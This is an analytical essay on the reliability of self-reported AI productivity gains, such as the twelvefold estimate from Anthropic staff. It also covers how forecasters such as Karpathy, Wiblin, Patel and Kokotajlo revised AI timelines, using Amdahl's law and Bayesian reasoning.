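METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two others and knew too little to judge another two. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity, not greater value.

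### The twelvefold gain at Anthropic

Anthropic employees have reported the largest gains. In October 2026, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures come from informal polls on the company's Slack.

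According to Infobae, METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not the same as a faster company. Infobae also describes the answers as estimates of how much faster people could work, not how productive they were. That difference seems to matter, because respondents to METR's survey gave a much higher figure for speed than for value.

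An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum user cites an earlier Anthropic system card, in which the uplift heavy users reported had a median of 2x but a mean of more than 3x. A few very high answers must have pulled up the mean. If the same happened in October, the typical employee's estimate was well below 12x.

The gain could still be large. METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's staff use models that nobody outside the company can buy. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's report, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

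An earlier staff survey at Anthropic had the opposite problem, since its design may have made AI look weaker than it was. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It then used their answers in its February 2026 risk report as the main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, found several faults:

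- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have thought the chance was 40%, and the survey would have recorded no disagreement with Anthropic's conclusion.
- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a more dangerous level. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
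- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to discuss their answers, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the survey, such as its own tests and the months in which customers had used the model without automating any important field of research.

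### From one task to a whole job

A person can correctly estimate a twelvefold gain on some tasks and still gain much less overall. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts how much time Claude Code had saved seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The estimates ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code. The METR researcher who made the estimates believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because they covered only those tasks.

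Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, shows the size of the difference. If p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, measured before the person had AI, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast. In a 40-hour week, 20 hours of work shrink to 1 hour 40 minutes, and the 20 hours that AI can't help with stay the same. The same work now takes 21 hours 40 minutes, an overall speed-up of about 1.8x. Even if the assisted half took no time, the speed-up would only be 2x.

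| Share of work that AI makes 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.8x |
| 75% | 3.2x |
| 90% | 5.7x |
| 100% | 12x |

For Anthropic's researchers to be 12 times as fast overall, AI would have to eliminate about 92% of the time their work used to take, including much of the time they spend on meetings, reading and deciding what to try. It seems more likely that many of them were thinking of the tasks they give to AI, although this isn't clear from the published accounts of the polls.

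The 1.8x figure is a maximum because it leaves out the time needed to write instructions and check results, unless the 12x figure already includes that time. The law also applies only if people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of whatever has become faster, which raises their output but not necessarily its value.

### Where the errors come from

Evidence supports only some of the possible reasons why users misjudge how much AI helps them. The 2025 trial was designed to measure the slowdown, so even its detailed data help explain why the work took longer more than why the developers thought it had taken less time.

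When users judge how much time AI saves them, they may overlook the time they spend waiting for it and checking its work. In the trial's 74 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. On the one-hour task, which took 71 minutes with AI, that comes to about nine minutes. A developer who forgot all nine would remember 62 minutes, far more than the 48 implied by the developers' estimate. Overlooking waiting and checking can therefore explain less than half of the error.

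People may also mistake saved effort for saved time. An hour spent reading and correcting code can be less tiring than an hour spent writing it, and so may feel shorter. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues found it unclear whether developers had knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, and they did not test whether the ease distorted developers' sense of time. Waiting and checking leave much of the misjudgment unexplained. Such a distortion could plausibly explain the rest, but so could optimism, because the developers' estimate hardly changed between the start of the trial and the end.

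Tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick can inflate estimates of how much AI speeds up work. METR gives the example of a person who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 weeks, so the person can accurately report a 3.9x speed-up. But the website would not have been worth making without AI, and the gain in value may be tiny. METR's survey put the gain from AI at 3x for speed and at most 2x for value. That gap fits this explanation, though METR had expected a larger one and both figures are people's own estimates. In the 2025 trial, developers had to choose their tasks in advance, which mostly rules out this error. They could still do more within each task, and they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI.

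Other errors make AI look less useful than it is. A user who thinks only about time may overlook gains in quality, or valuable projects that would have been impossible without AI. METR's value questions should capture such projects, but respondents find value harder to estimate than time.

Memory matters most when users judge the pace of progress, because someone who forgets how weak earlier models were will conclude that little has changed. In METR's survey, people recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025. The developers in the trial, which was under way that month, had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, or an uplift of about 1.3x. So there is no sign that memories had shifted, although the two groups were different people. But the trial measured 0.84x, meaning that AI slowed the developers down, and the survey respondents may have been just as wrong about 2025 as the developers were.

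If users overstate AI's help by the same factor every year, their estimates still give the correct growth rate. The survey's rise from 1.3x to 2x would then be a real increase of about 54%. But if the true figure was 0.84x in March 2025, as in the trial, and 2x in March 2026, the real increase would be about 140%, and users would have missed most of it. It is just as possible that users overstated the increase. If enthusiasm for AI grew faster than the help it gave, the rise in self-reported uplift is too steep, and so are forecasts that extend the rising estimates of Anthropic's staff. METR would like to survey the same people again over several years, which would at least show whether their estimates for 2026 change in hindsight.

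## How hands-on use has changed forecasters' minds

People who misjudge how much time AI saves them may still learn what it can and can't do by using it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, several well-known forecasters and commentators changed their minds about AI, some of them after trying a new model. Others used AI every day but changed their forecasts mainly because of other people's data.

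### Changes that began with use

On 17 October 2025, Patel published an interview with Andrej Karpathy titled "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and that agents did not work yet. Two months later he tried some new coding agents. In a passage Wiblin quotes, he wrote "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

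The introduction to Wiblin's episode calls this a complete reversal. Karpathy had changed his mind about agents, but the passage is about programming and gives no new date for AGI. Someone can hand most of their coding to an agent and still expect AGI to take ten years.

Karpathy had spent months hand-tuning his setup for training the small language model GPT-2 when he tested an agent on it in March 2026. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent worked for one night and found adjustments he had missed. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever success can be measured objectively. He expected less of agents on other work, saying "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." His tuning made the baseline hard to beat, but without results from earlier agents on the same setup, the test doesn't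 show how fast agents were improving.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo changed one input to his forecast because his experience with Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year. That threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 11 months if it doubles every seven. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the new requirement probably explains only part of the change.

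No benchmark shows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so using a model is a reasonable way to think about this input. But the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, so Kokotajlo had to imagine what an AI could do with a horizon more than a thousand times as long.

Commenters on a LessWrong post, *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI*, disagreed about how much Opus 4.6 had improved. One felt that it was as capable as a junior engineer, which no earlier model had been. Another thought it was "not that much better than Opus 4.5" and attributed the high measurement to METR's tasks being saturated.

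Agents seemed to improve suddenly in December 2025, although the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no jump. Wiblin suggests that models had been making fewer mistakes at each step, and had reached the point where giving them a well-specified task was faster than doing it yourself. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that fails at 2% of steps completes the job 13% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. A user who tries all three models sees them go from unreliable to useful, even though the error rate fell by the same proportion each time. Karpathy's experience was therefore good evidence that agents had become useful to programmers, but weak evidence that progress had sped up.

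### Changes that came mostly from reports

Wiblin was a heavy user who expected progress to slow. At the end of 2024 he had struggled to find any practical use for AI, but by January 2026 he was using it for hours a day, and it had helped him work out why his nose was always congested. Yet in his episode that month, he explained that experts had become more pessimistic because more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and companies could not afford to keep increasing that thinking time.

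He later called the episode possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". By July he had moved his expectations for fully automated AI research forward by about a year:

| Fully automated AI research would be | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking | in 2027 | in 2026 |
| Imaginable | in 2028 | in 2027 |
| Plausible | in 2029 or 2030 | in 2028 |

Wiblin gave five reasons for the change. The first was that useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, which he knew largely from other programmers' reports. The other four were the growth of AI companies' revenue, Anthropic's account of how AI was speeding up its work, the jump in capability with Claude Mythos, and an analysis by Redwood Research. Redwood found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks, even as the tasks got longer, which undermined his main argument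 from January. He also counted AI's continued weakness at messy real-world tasks as evidence on the other side.

Patel moved further in 2025, the year he tried models on his own work. In June, his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* called the models' inability to learn on the job a huge bottleneck. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". He thought models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

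Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that on 13 November 2026 Patel said AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, "and possibly only a couple of months away". In the passages quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he bases his argument on progress in mathematics, not on his own trials of the models. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is similar because in both fields persistence helps, as does the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, and researchers can check the results.

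Patel had overestimated what success in mathematics would show about AI once before. He asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be just another benchmark, and in a later conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel granted that Sanderson had been right. Patel's new claim is narrower because it generalizes from mathematics only to AI research, but it could fail for the same reason if research depends heavily on judgment that nobody can check quickly.

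Even people with access to unreleased models often argue from public data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly came to the view that AI may soon automate AI research. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he supported this view with published evidence that readers can check, such as METR's time horizons.

Forecasters who changed their minds in November 2026 did so mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Rodriguez notes that they included some experts who had thought such a speed-up was further off. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes how differently people reacted to the report. Some prominent members of the AI safety community said the findings made them feel physically ill. Sceptics pointed to a lack of rigour or to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which had grown even faster. Some of the sceptics work at companies that build frontier models, including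 David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were speaking for themselves.

### Close contact without conversion

Narayanan and Kapoor have watched agents work more closely than most people, and they remain sceptical that AI is about to take over AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which their team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

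The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing course. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it all. These details show what was missing better than a pass or fail would. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew the submissions were written by AI and may have preferred their own approach.

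Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts much more of what enthusiastic users report. It agrees that AI tools are "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs" and that AI improves itself, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. Someone can therefore find the tools transformative at work and still reject the forecast of an intelligence explosion.

Marcus still thinks language models are not enough by themselves, but his timeline for human-level AI has shortened. Wiblin cites a 2025 article in which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote that Marcus and LeCun once thought it was decades away and now think it is about ten years away. That change came before the models of 2026.

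Marcus took GPT-6 Astra's success in September as support for the hybrid systems he had long recommended. He may be right, but using a new model can hardly change his mind if he takes weak models as confirming his diagnosis and strong ones as showing that companies took his advice. Naam, who also doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, is more open to correction. He says he "could well be next" to join the forecasters who underestimated progress.

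### Trying the same task again

One session shows roughly how good a model is at one task. To learn anything about the rate of progress, a user has to try the same task on successive models, and needs at least three to see whether the rate has changed.

Some researchers have tested AI on their own work. *Monday AI Radar 12* reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave AI a couple of his recent projects. It failed, but in an informative way. A researcher who does this knows what a good answer looks like, and if they keep the projects private and repeat the test, they have a small benchmark that developers can't tune their models to.

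The comparison is only fair if the user keeps the instructions and the scoring rule the same. People get better at writing instructions, and they may credit the new model with an improvement that is partly due to their better instructions. The user should also save the old model's answers, because companies withdraw old models and memory is unreliable.

Small tests are noisy too. Suppose someone tries two models on ten tasks, and each model has a 40% chance of completing each task. The second model will still beat the first by two or more tasks about a quarter of the time. Running each task several times reduces the noise, but the test then takes much longer.

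Wiblin describes a larger test of this kind, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. A lower score doesn't always mean a less able model, because some recent models did worse after their developers trained them to behave more ethically, and the most profitable strategy is ruthless.

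A café in Stockholm run by an AI manager is a more realistic test. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. After two months, about $2,000 of the original $18,000 was left. This is useful evidence about the models of 2026, but nobody ran the same café with 2025 models, so there are no earlier results to compare.

Narayanan and Kapoor's method is also hard to repeat. It works because the agents cannot find the answers online. Once the original papers are public, the team needs new questions for the next generation of models and has to judge whether those questions are as hard as the old ones.

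### How far one session should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified change. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if one view is true than if the other is. Suppose someone gives even odds to fast and slow progress, then tries a new model on a hard task. The session has a 60% chance of going well if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. If it goes well, the probability of fast progress becomes:

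(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

An impressive story on social media is much weaker evidence, because when tens of thousands of programmers try a new model, somebody will have an astonishing result to post whether progress is fast or slow.

| Evidence | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if it is slow | Belief in fast progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session that goes well | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
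| A session that goes badly | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| A story that would have spread almost regardless | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |

Twenty such stories would move the belief to about 75% if they were independent. They usually aren't, because they concern the same model and reach the reader through the same few accounts. A second session with the same model also provides less evidence than the first.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies similar reasoning to software engineering. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 both performed well above the writer's expectations, but some models are bound to be large jumps, so this alone gave little reason to change a forecast. The writer changed theirs after Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations again, and demonstrations of agents completing very large tasks also contributed. With the invented figures above, two independent surprises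 would raise a belief from 50% to 69%.

### Updating too late and too much

When METR published its report in November, Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly. He thought people who made large changes were probably right to do so, but that needing to meant they had made a mistake earlier. In his next post on the subject, he asked whether those people had really needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

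Forecasters' starting probabilities explain part of the difference. Evidence that moves someone from 50% to 60% moves someone at 90% only to 93%. Outsiders also have good reason to wait for independent confirmation, because a company preparing to sell shares might claim rapid progress whether or not it was happening. Its claim alone should move them less than the same finding from METR, whose staff had not expected a large acceleration.

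Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer when people could predict the change. In the example, a good session raises the belief to 60% and a bad one lowers it to 40%. Since each is equally likely beforehand, the average is still 50%. A forecaster who feels sure that the next model will be impressive should therefore raise the forecast before the release.

The opposite mistake is to revise the forecast too much after each release. Wiblin reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, although he reads Epoch AI's index as showing that models were improving at least as fast as ever. In February 2026, Mowshowitz summed up the mood in a heading in *AI #156 Part 1*: "Expectations fast and slow, and now fast again."

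Large changes in a forecast require strong evidence. To go from 80% confidence in fast progress to 40%, a person should have seen something six times as likely if progress is slow as if it is fast. The GPT-5 launch was weaker evidence than that, because the model was on the existing trend. Going back to 80% because of Opus 4.5 would require equally strong evidence for fast progress.

In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that there had been "too much updating", and that only part of it was people catching up. But forecasters who wait for several models before changing a forecast can fall behind, as Cotra found when her January predictions looked too cautious within weeks.
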